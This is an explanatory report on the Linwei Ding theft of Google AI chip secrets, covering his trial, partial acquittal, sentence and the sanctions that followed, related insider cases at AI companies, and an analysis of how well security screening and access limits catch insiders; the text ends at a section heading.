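Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centers. His job also gave him access to confidential documents about Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for itself.

He began copying documents in May 2022. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he pasted text from internal files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged file transfers from its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

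The documents covered the design of the chips, the software they use to communicate, and the program that divides work among thousands of them. A company would need all three to build an AI supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights or the training recipes that Chinese recruiters value.

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Beijing company called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer. It paid 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for the company. He then founded his own start-up, Zhisuan, which planned to make software for managing AI supercomputers. By the end of May 2023 he was its chief executive, and he did not tell Google about either company.

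MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, accepted Zhisuan into its program, and an affiliate took a 7% stake in return for capital. On November 24, 2023, Ding pitched the company to investors in Beijing. A few days later, he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he prepared an application to a talent program in Shanghai.

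Google caught Ding partly by chance. On December 2, while he was in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Google found those only after it learned on December 29 of his pitch in Beijing and searched his network history. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was abroad. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

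### Why the page counts differ

News reports give very different figures for what Ding stole, mostly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files that prosecutors had identified by the first indictment, in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files alleged in the second indictment, in February 2025 |
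| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 |
| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors charged as trade secrets |
| More than 2,000 pages | The combined length of those 105 documents |

Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports how the first two figures grew between the indictments. The total of 1,255 comes from Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, and the figure of 105 comes from Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

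The last row of the table is an inference. The 2,000 pages seem to be the 105 charged documents, since the Justice Department describes the pages as confidential information containing trade secrets. If so, the charged documents average about 19 pages each, compared with 11 for the whole collection, and about one page in seven of what Ding took contained material that prosecutors asked the jury to treat as a trade secret.

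### The trial

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The second indictment sorted the documents into seven categories and charged each category once as theft and once as economic espionage, for a total of 14 counts.

Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the word "espionage" in the section's title made no difference because the statute's text "requires no such government interaction" (Courthouse News).

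At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. After the trial, however, he rejected a defense claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Law360 reported.

At trial, the defense argued mainly that the documents were not trade secrets. Over 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information had appeared in patents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that one of Ding's lawyers told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime". The law requires only reasonable measures to protect trade secrets, and prosecutors pointed to Google's guards, badge readers, network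 logs, confidentiality agreements and limits on what employees could access from China.

The two sides also disputed what Ding planned to do. Prosecution experts said the documents would have let him skip large parts of a design process that took Google more than ten years. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on every count after about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

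For the espionage counts, prosecutors relied partly on Ding's talent-program application, in which he promised to help China achieve "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". They also cited a presentation for investors that quoted Chinese government policies on AI. Neither is strong evidence by itself, because a founder who wants public money has a reason to say that his company serves the nation. The Justice Department described more specific evidence that Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government, by helping one to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips, but the timing of those plans complicated the case.

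### Why the espionage verdicts failed

A judge can overturn a guilty verdict only if no reasonable juror could have reached it, even when the evidence is viewed in the prosecution's favor. In June 2026, Judge Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, but he postponed a decision on whether Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

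The order of events shows why that question was difficult:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploads the documents to his personal account |
| June 2022 | Rongshu offers him a job |
| By the end of May 2023 | He is running Zhisuan |
| September and October 2023 | Evidence shows that he intends to work with state-controlled entities |
| November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors and cites Chinese AI policy |
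| December 2023 | He applies to the talent program and downloads the documents to his own computer |

Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state came mostly from the following autumn. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did five or six months later, Courthouse News reported. Ding could have copied files in 2022 to improve his job prospects and thought of state customers only after founding a company that needed them.

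The first of the government's two answers was that a jury could infer that Ding had planned from May 2022 to make Zhisuan succeed by working with the Chinese government. The dates make this doubtful, because he was discussing a job at a different company that summer and did not start setting up Zhisuan until around the beginning of 2023.

Prosecutors' second, better answer was that the uploads and the download were stages of one continuing crime. Ding had already made plans involving state-controlled entities when he downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

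On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he described the conduct shown at trial as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026) note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. A muddled series of plans makes it harder to show that the defendant had a foreign government in mind from the start.

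The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the result to the difference between a commercial recipient in China and the Chinese government. That distinction is correct but leaves out the timing. Chhabria accepted at the June hearing that there was evidence from autumn 2023 of plans with state-controlled entities. The acquittal therefore means only that prosecutors failed to connect the thefts they had presented to the jury with any wish Ding had to help the Chinese state.

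Prosecutors can avoid the same mistake by charging each act of copying separately and matching it to evidence of intent from the same period. Neither of Chhabria's rulings binds other judges, so the appeals court's decision will matter more for future cases.

### The sentence and the appeals

The seven remaining counts carried up to ten years each. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. Receiving a sentence one day short of a year may matter more to Ding than the fine, because immigration law treats a theft conviction with a sentence of at least one year as an "aggravated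 felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. A noncitizen can still be deportable on other grounds.

Ding's sentence was light compared with some others. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California who admitted one count of stealing missile-detection technology, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Justice Department. Gong's files had direct military uses, whereas nobody proved that another company had received Ding's documents or built anything with them.

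Both sides have appealed. Ding is challenging his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department wants the espionage verdicts restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Next Web calls the government's task demanding, but the standard of review helps prosecutors. The appeals court will review the evidence without deferring to Chhabria and must read it in favor of the jury's verdict. If the government wins, the court can restore that verdict without a second trial.

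### Sanctions on the start-up and its investors

On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that allows sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

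The US Treasury put five Chinese entities on a list for limited sanctions over the theft of Google trade secrets. The listing does not automatically freeze their assets, but Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that investors have until January 19, 2027, to complete some transactions. The sanctions probably change little for Zhisuan, but MiraclePlus invests in many Chinese start-ups and could lose American funding for all of them.

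The sanctions do not contradict the acquittal, because this law requires no link to a foreign government and the State Department doesn't have to prove its case to a jury. The law applies only to thefts on or after January 5, 2023, so it could cover only the last few months of uploads and whatever Ding did later that year. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department said that Ding had told MiraclePlus about his experience with Google's internal technology and that the firm had given him seed money. But an investor could know that a founder had worked at Google and promised to match its technology without knowing that he had copied the files, and no court has decided what MiraclePlus knew.

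China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures," ABC News reported. The ministry said Chinese progress in AI came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. One engineer's case could not prove or disprove such a broad claim.

### Cases that did not allege espionage

Prosecutors have charged a Saudi employee of OpenAI with intercepting conversations, and the court has set a trial for January 2027. The charge concerns how someone obtained information rather than what it was worth, so the government would not have to identify a trade secret or show that OpenAI had protected one. This could matter in AI because researchers discuss failed experiments and half-formed ideas that they never write down, and a recording preserves those conversations. The charge also doesn't require a foreign beneficiary. Neither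 a conviction nor the defendant's nationality would show that the Saudi government had wanted the recordings.

In February 2026, prosecutors charged three Iranian-born engineers in California, two sisters and the husband of one of them, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The files concerned the security of phone processors, not AI models. The indictment alleges that the three moved hundreds of files to personal accounts and devices, and that one sister photographed her husband's work screen the night before the couple flew to Iran. Prosecutors say someone later opened those photographs in Iran. They charged theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. Opening a file in Iran does not prove that the Iranian government received it or that anyone had planned to give it to the government.

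Rival American companies make similar accusations against each other's recruits. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI claimed that he had sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, then copied confidential files about its Grok models, and that he had admitted taking documents and hiding the evidence. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

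xAI brought this civil case under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue directly. It needed to show only that its claims were more likely true than not, and it could ask for damages or a court order but not a prison sentence. The law also protects ordinary job changes by barring judges from restricting someone's new employment merely because of what that person knows.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired several employees to get hold of their secrets. In February 2026, the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint but let xAI file another. It had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or used what they took. The Justice Department had a similar problem with Ding. Evidence that an employee copied files is often plentiful because computers keep records, but it says little about whether the recipient asked for them.

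Prosecutors sometimes bring charges even when both companies are American. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of its files before leaving in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. The government charged him with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he went to prison. In a comparable case with a Chinese employer, Xiaolang Zhang received a 120-day sentence after admitting that he stole a circuit design from Apple's self-driving car project before a planned move to the Chinese carmaker XPeng.

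| Case | Accusation | Who was supposed to benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Theft and economic espionage | His own start-up and, prosecutors said, the Chinese state | Theft proved and espionage not; both sides have appealed |
| OpenAI recordings | Intercepting conversations | Not part of the charge | Trial set for January 2027 |
| Iranian-born engineers | Theft, conspiracy and obstruction | No foreign government, as charged | Charged in February 2026 |
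| xAI against Li | Civil trade secret claim | OpenAI, according to xAI | Temporary limits on his work |
| Levandowski | Theft | Himself and his new company | Guilty plea, then a pardon |
| Zhang | Theft | Himself and a Chinese carmaker | Guilty plea and 120 days |

These cases do not settle Chhabria's doubt about whether the government would have prosecuted Ding if another country had been involved. Levandowski's prosecution shows that the government can pursue a theft that benefits an American company, and his original sentence was longer than Ding's. But the judge in Google's widely reported civil case against Uber had already referred the matter to prosecutors. Two defendants are also too few to show whether the government usually treats such thefts alike.

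### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

The most prominent accusation of Chinese spying on the AI industry had produced no charge by December 2026. It concerns Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. The New York Times reported that Huang had been close to a Chinese business executive who, according to US intelligence, was gathering information for Beijing. The newspaper said Huang had acknowledged to Nvidia's board that the two had been intimate, according to *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. This reported acknowledgment is not evidence that the executive was a spy or that Huang revealed anything confidential.

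Beijing denied the allegation twice. Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reported the first denial on October 30. On November 8, Nvidia's board announced an investigation into whether Huang had been the "target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to AP's *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the allegation unsubstantiated and "nothing but smears against China".

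American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, of routing Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. President Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Jensen Huang, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation by December 1. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings, and notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials. Nvidia reinstated Huang as president and chief executive in late November, which brought more scrutiny from Congress, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

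Even if the intelligence assessment is right, an attempt to get information from someone may have failed. Huang's public lobbying for chip sales to China isn't useful evidence, since Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want them. George Chen, a consultant quoted by ABC News, said the important questions were whether Huang knew of any espionage and whether any sensitive information had leaked. Nobody has publicly answered either question.

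### State direction, private gain and company rivalry

No court has found that a foreign government directed the theft of secrets from a leading American AI company. Prosecutors can prove such direction when they have the evidence, as they did against the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun. They presented no similar evidence at Ding's trial and did not claim that a Chinese official had told him to take the files. The acquittal of the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua shows that state ownership is not enough for a conviction.

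Private gain is much better documented. The Wire China (2026), which reported from Ding's trial, describes him as a software engineer who dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur. Levandowski also wanted his own company, and Zhang was leaving for a new job. In all three cases, the files could have given the engineer something to offer an investor or employer beyond skill and experience.

The Chinese government may still have encouraged Ding without directing him. It had made AI computing a national priority, and its talent programs offered money to people who brought expertise home. Such policies can make stolen technology more valuable even if no official knows about the theft. An internal Zhisuan memo from December 2023 listed government agencies and universities among possible customers. American law handles such cases poorly. If prosecutors could infer intent to help the state from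 any plan to sell to state bodies, they could charge many ordinary business thefts as espionage, because those bodies are important customers in China. But prosecutors who must show that intent at the moment of copying will often lose against people who steal first and look for customers later.

The disputes between American companies suggest that some of this theft would happen even without foreign rivals, because competitors will pay for the same knowledge wherever they are based. But the number of criminal cases doesn't measure how common theft for China is compared with theft for American companies. An employer can sue a competitor in California more easily than one in Shanghai, so it has more reason to call the FBI when the recipient is Chinese. The cases also leave out thieves nobody caught, and a trained spy would probably make fewer mistakes than Ding, who pitched his start-up on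 a public stage while still working for Google.

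## Can security screening find the few who steal without excluding the rest?

Google learned of Linwei Ding's first uploads about 19 months after they began, when he was already running a company in China. Universities, AI companies and government agencies screen researchers to try to catch such people sooner, but nearly everyone they check has done nothing wrong. Screening works best when an employer applies it to the few people who can reach its most valuable secrets, and investigates any warning signs further. Excluding people by nationality works much worse, because it probably turns away hundreds of honest researchers for each thief it stops.

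### University research and the JASON report

Universities screen researchers mainly by requiring them to disclose foreign ties. JASON, a group of independent scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, recommended this approach in December 2019, after the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked how to protect basic research without closing it to foreigners. JASON's report, *Fundamental Research Security*, described real problems, such as undisclosed foreign commitments, but found that their scale was unclear. It proposed that universities and the NSF treat failures to disclose like other breaches of research integrity, such as faking data. It opposed new restrictions on basic research and endorsed a 1985 presidential directive, under which the government classifies the work it needs to protect and leaves the rest open.

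The government eventually followed much of this advice. The NSF appointed its first head of research security in 2020, but the Justice Department was still prosecuting professors under the China Initiative for omissions that JASON wanted universities to handle. In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which required funding agencies to standardize what applicants must disclose about foreign jobs, money and contracts. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funds must also run a research security program that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training.

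The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further and barred members of "malign" talent programs from federal research grants. A program is malign if it asks for something improper, such as handing over an employer's inventions or hiding the contract, and its sponsor is based in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia or appears on a US government list. The California professor who spends her summers in Hangzhou could keep her American grants if her contract had no such terms and she reported it. If the contract forbade her to tell her university, she would have to choose between the contract and the grants.

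She must also certify to the funding agency that she does not belong to such a program. A direct question removes some of the ambiguity that made the case against Gang Chen fail, because she could not say later that she was never asked.

The NSF consulted JASON again, and in 2024 the group advised it to judge sensitivity project by project, because fields such as AI are too broad to restrict entirely. That June the NSF announced a new review of proposals, starting with quantum technology. Its staff check whether applicants currently hold positions at organizations under US restrictions, whether they left out any ties, and whether the work has foreseeable military uses.

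The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out that an applicant rejected under a funding ban still has her idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, in rare cases from a hostile government. Disclosure rules cannot fix this problem, and if the United States then revokes her visa, she takes the idea with her.

### Deemed exports and the June 2026 letter

Consular officers usually check a foreign researcher when she applies for her visa. If she joins a company, the deemed-export rule may require another check. Her employer needs a license to release controlled technology to her if it would need one to send the same technology to her country. The rule exempts published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, so it affects company laboratories much more than universities. It also treats permanent residents like citizens.

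Defense contractors and chipmakers handle the rule with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends that AI companies adopt such plans and also log what employees ask a model and what it answers. Recording who opened which file, as a factory can, would not be enough, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored, for example during a test of whether it could help build a weapon.

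The article also proposes to match the depth of vetting to the damage a person could do:

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Nothing especially sensitive (most staff) | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests involving hacking and weapons | A review of travel, contacts and business ties abroad |
| Model weights, or the power to disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, as for a security clearance |

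Chinese citizens would still face more obstacles than others. An employer can release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a license, but no similar exception covers China. The employer must apply for each person separately, and that person cannot do the controlled work until the government decides. Separate rules cover military technology, and under them the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens. Just Security predicts that companies will exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

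On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied a much cruder rule, telling Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a security review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

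For those 18 days, the rule treated a British engineer at Anthropic the same as a Chinese one, and neither could regain access by passing a background check. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. Yet a week before the letter, the president had issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, including by helping them vet staff.

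### How AI companies screen their own staff

AI companies have said more about their precautions since 2025, though mostly in general terms. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access limits and monitoring for insider risk, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

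OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. It separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also trained staff to recognize recruitment by foreign spies, including romantic approaches. At Meta, employees outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Google has mostly described controls on its systems. At Ding's trial it pointed to badge readers and network logs, and Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for stronger protection of model weights as models become more dangerous.

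The companies are also hiring investigators. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22 in a year, and Nvidia has made 16 in 2026. The figures come from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data. They show how worried the companies are, but the companies have not published how many people their checks flag or how many of those are innocent.

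The arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how little a background check may reveal. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). He also had a green card, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him.

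Ordinary physical security worked better. Staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room about two days after someone installed it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates, though he wasn't authorized to use the room. A court has yet to decide whether he put the device there.

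The arrest revived an older argument about whom these companies should employ. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post at length, reports that the investor Shaun Maguire and Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril urged the industry to focus on hiring American citizens. In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer had told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of his department's concerns about the company. In April, by contrast, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign employees a "national strategic asset" and wanted them to become citizens faster. She estimated that only half of the world's 300 best AI researchers are American.

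### How large is the threat?

To know how common theft is, one would need the number of people who steal and the number who could have. None of the well-known figures contains both:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,000 | Open FBI investigations into suspected Chinese theft of information or technology, January 2022 |
| 152 | Publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States, 2000 to 2020 |
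| About 600,000 | Chinese intelligence and security personnel, as a European agency estimates |
| More than 100 | Researchers whom Chinese intelligence may have used without their knowledge, according to Britain's MI5 |
| 90% | One former Anthropic researcher's confidence that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic |

The FBI figure counts suspicions, as does the number of new cases Christopher Wray cited in 2020. By 2022 he said agents were opening a new case about every 12 hours. If the number of open cases was steady, the average case stayed open for nearly three years. That number would grow if the bureau closed cases more slowly, even if the number of people stealing did not rise. Many of the cases concern hackers in China, whom no employer could have screened.

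The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compiled the 152 cases from public sources in an early edition of its *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*. The total excludes about 50 attempts to smuggle weapons or controlled technology and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits against Chinese entities. It includes hacking, which accounts for nine of the 13 entries for 2013. Three quarters of the cases date from 2010 or later, but CSIS cautions that this may partly reflect more reporting and a government more willing to blame China. The survey doesn't cover spies who were never caught or the millions of people who had access to secrets and kept them secret.

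The survey is more useful as a description of known spies. Where CSIS could identify the people involved and their aims, 45% of cases involved Chinese military or government employees and 30% involved private Chinese citizens. A third involved people who weren't Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some cases must fall into more than one group.

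*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a November 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, bases its argument on individual cases. It describes employees who take files to a new job, others who stay and keep passing on information, and others who let outsiders in. These distinctions help a security team decide what to look for, because each type leaves different traces. Someone about to resign may download a great deal in a week, while someone who stays can copy a few pages a month.

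The report can't show how many employees do any of this. It cites a 2019 estimate that 600 people recruited through Thousand Talents worked for American companies, and names two of them who were involved in attempts to steal trade secrets. Two in 600 would be a poor estimate of the true rate, because others may have stolen without anyone noticing, and people who joined a Chinese talent program differ from the average engineer. ITIF also assumes that any expertise a person applies for a Chinese entity will help China's military. On that assumption, a researcher who lawfully takes a job designing medical software in Hangzhou is part of the threat, and almost no screening would be strict enough.

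Officials gave stronger warnings in 2026, but with figures that are even less relevant to employees. The estimate of 600,000 people comes from a Wall Street Journal report that The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) summarizes. The estimate includes the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police force, so many of these people probably never deal with foreign companies. The article also reports an FBI estimate that China's state-backed hackers outnumber the whole American cybersecurity workforce by 50 to one. That seems to be a garbled version of a comparison Wray used to make with the FBI's own cyber staff.

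The 90% figure, which the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) attributes to Jacob Coxon, is compatible with very few spies. If two companies together employed 10,000 people, a 90% chance that at least one was a spy would correspond to an average of two or three spies. Coxon could therefore be right even if more than 99.9% of the staff were honest.

### Why most of the people a check flags are innocent

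Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are stealing. Its security team has a check that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but most employers would be glad to have a check that accurate.

The check finds four of the five thieves. It also flags 5% of the 4,995 honest employees, or about 250 people, so only 1.6% of the roughly 254 people flagged are thieves. Honest employees outnumber thieves so heavily that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

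Changing one assumption at a time shows what would make the list more useful:

| Change | People flagged | Thieves among them | Share who are thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 4 | 1.6% |
| The check catches every thief | 255 | 5 | 2% |
| There are 50 thieves instead of five | 288 | 40 | 14% |
| The check wrongly flags only 0.5% | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Everyone flagged goes through a second, independent check of the same quality | 16 | 3 | 20% |
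| The company checks only the 250 people who can reach its model weights, and all five thieves are among them | 16 | 4 | 25% |

Catching every thief would barely improve on the original check, because almost everyone it flagged would still be innocent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. So does checking fewer people, provided the thieves are among them, which is likely if the company is worried about theft of something only 250 employees can open. A second check helps only if it examines something different. If one test flags people who often travel to China and another flags people who often call China, both will mostly flag the same people, such as researchers whose parents live in Shanghai.

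Even the original list could be useful, depending on how the company uses it. If reviewing one person's file transfers takes a day, 33 investigators could check all 254 people in about eight working days, and most employees would never know. If the company instead dismissed everyone on the list, it would lose 62 honest employees for every thief. At Anthropic's average spending per employee, those 62 people cost about $80 million a year. A company might accept that loss to protect a model that cost a billion dollars to train, but it would also send 250 experienced people, with their tacit knowledge, to its competitors.

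### Nationality, conduct or access

The case for screening by nationality rests on the risk of coercion. A Chinese citizen may join a company with no intention of stealing anything and come under pressure years later, because her parents live in China or because she needs to renew her passport. A check of her conduct before then would find nothing. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the Korea Daily describes two men arrested for spying on the US Navy who said they had not been free to refuse China's Ministry of State Security. Nationality is also easy to check and harder to hide than a secret contract.

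But nationality is a poor guide to who will steal. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are Chinese citizens and that four of the five thieves are among them. A Chinese employee would then be 16 times as likely to steal as a colleague, a far larger difference than any public evidence supports. Excluding all 1,000 would stop the same four thieves as the check in the example and still miss the fifth, but it would remove 996 honest people instead of flagging 250 for a closer look.

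Citizenship is also not a very good guide to who is exposed to pressure. An engineer who became an American citizen last year may still have both parents in Shanghai, while a Chinese citizen who grew up in Toronto may have no close relatives in China. One of the two men in the Navy case was a U.S. permanent resident.

The losses would be especially large in AI. Just Security reports a CSET estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm", arguing that it shrinks American research and encourages China to build up its own. Simon recommends keeping education and basic research open while protecting a few clearly defined areas.

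Screening by conduct instead means checking for things that thieves do and honest people rarely do. Ding's copying and his undisclosed company would have been suspicious in an employee of any nationality, and together they would have justified a search months earlier. An honest researcher can also avoid suspicion by reporting an outside job, whereas she can't change where she was born.

The weakness of this approach is that employers often count foreign contacts as conduct. Just Security recommends reviewing regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their citizens and financial ties there, a list taken from the rules on military technology. A researcher from Shanghai who visits her parents every year, calls them on Sundays and owns a share of their apartment would meet all three criteria, while her American-born colleague in the same job would meet none. Such a review can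 amount to screening by nationality unless investigators give family ties little weight by themselves and look for secrecy, unexplained money or unusual copying.

Limits on access don't require anyone to guess who is dishonest. A company can keep model weights on a few closely watched machines, require two people to approve any transfer, and cap the amount of data that can leave its network. These measures work equally well against a Chinese engineer, an American one who wants to start her own company, and a hacker with a stolen password. They also protect honest employees, because there is little point in threatening an employee's parents for a file she can't open. Access limits are therefore the strongest of the three approaches for protecting written secrets.

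Limits on what a company's researchers can read and copy slow the work somewhat, because researchers solve problems faster when they can read each other's code and results. The limits also can't stop a researcher from explaining what she remembers to a new employer, and one who needs the whole training recipe to do her job will remember much of it.

The leading companies also still seem to have room to improve their security. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it required two people to authorize access to model weights and limited the flow of data out of its systems, but it did not require those protections to stop sophisticated insiders. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments have placed both companies below Level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. A company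 at Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but not the best state hackers. If the assessments are right, both companies could reduce the risk of theft considerably without screening anyone by country of birth.

### What employment law allows

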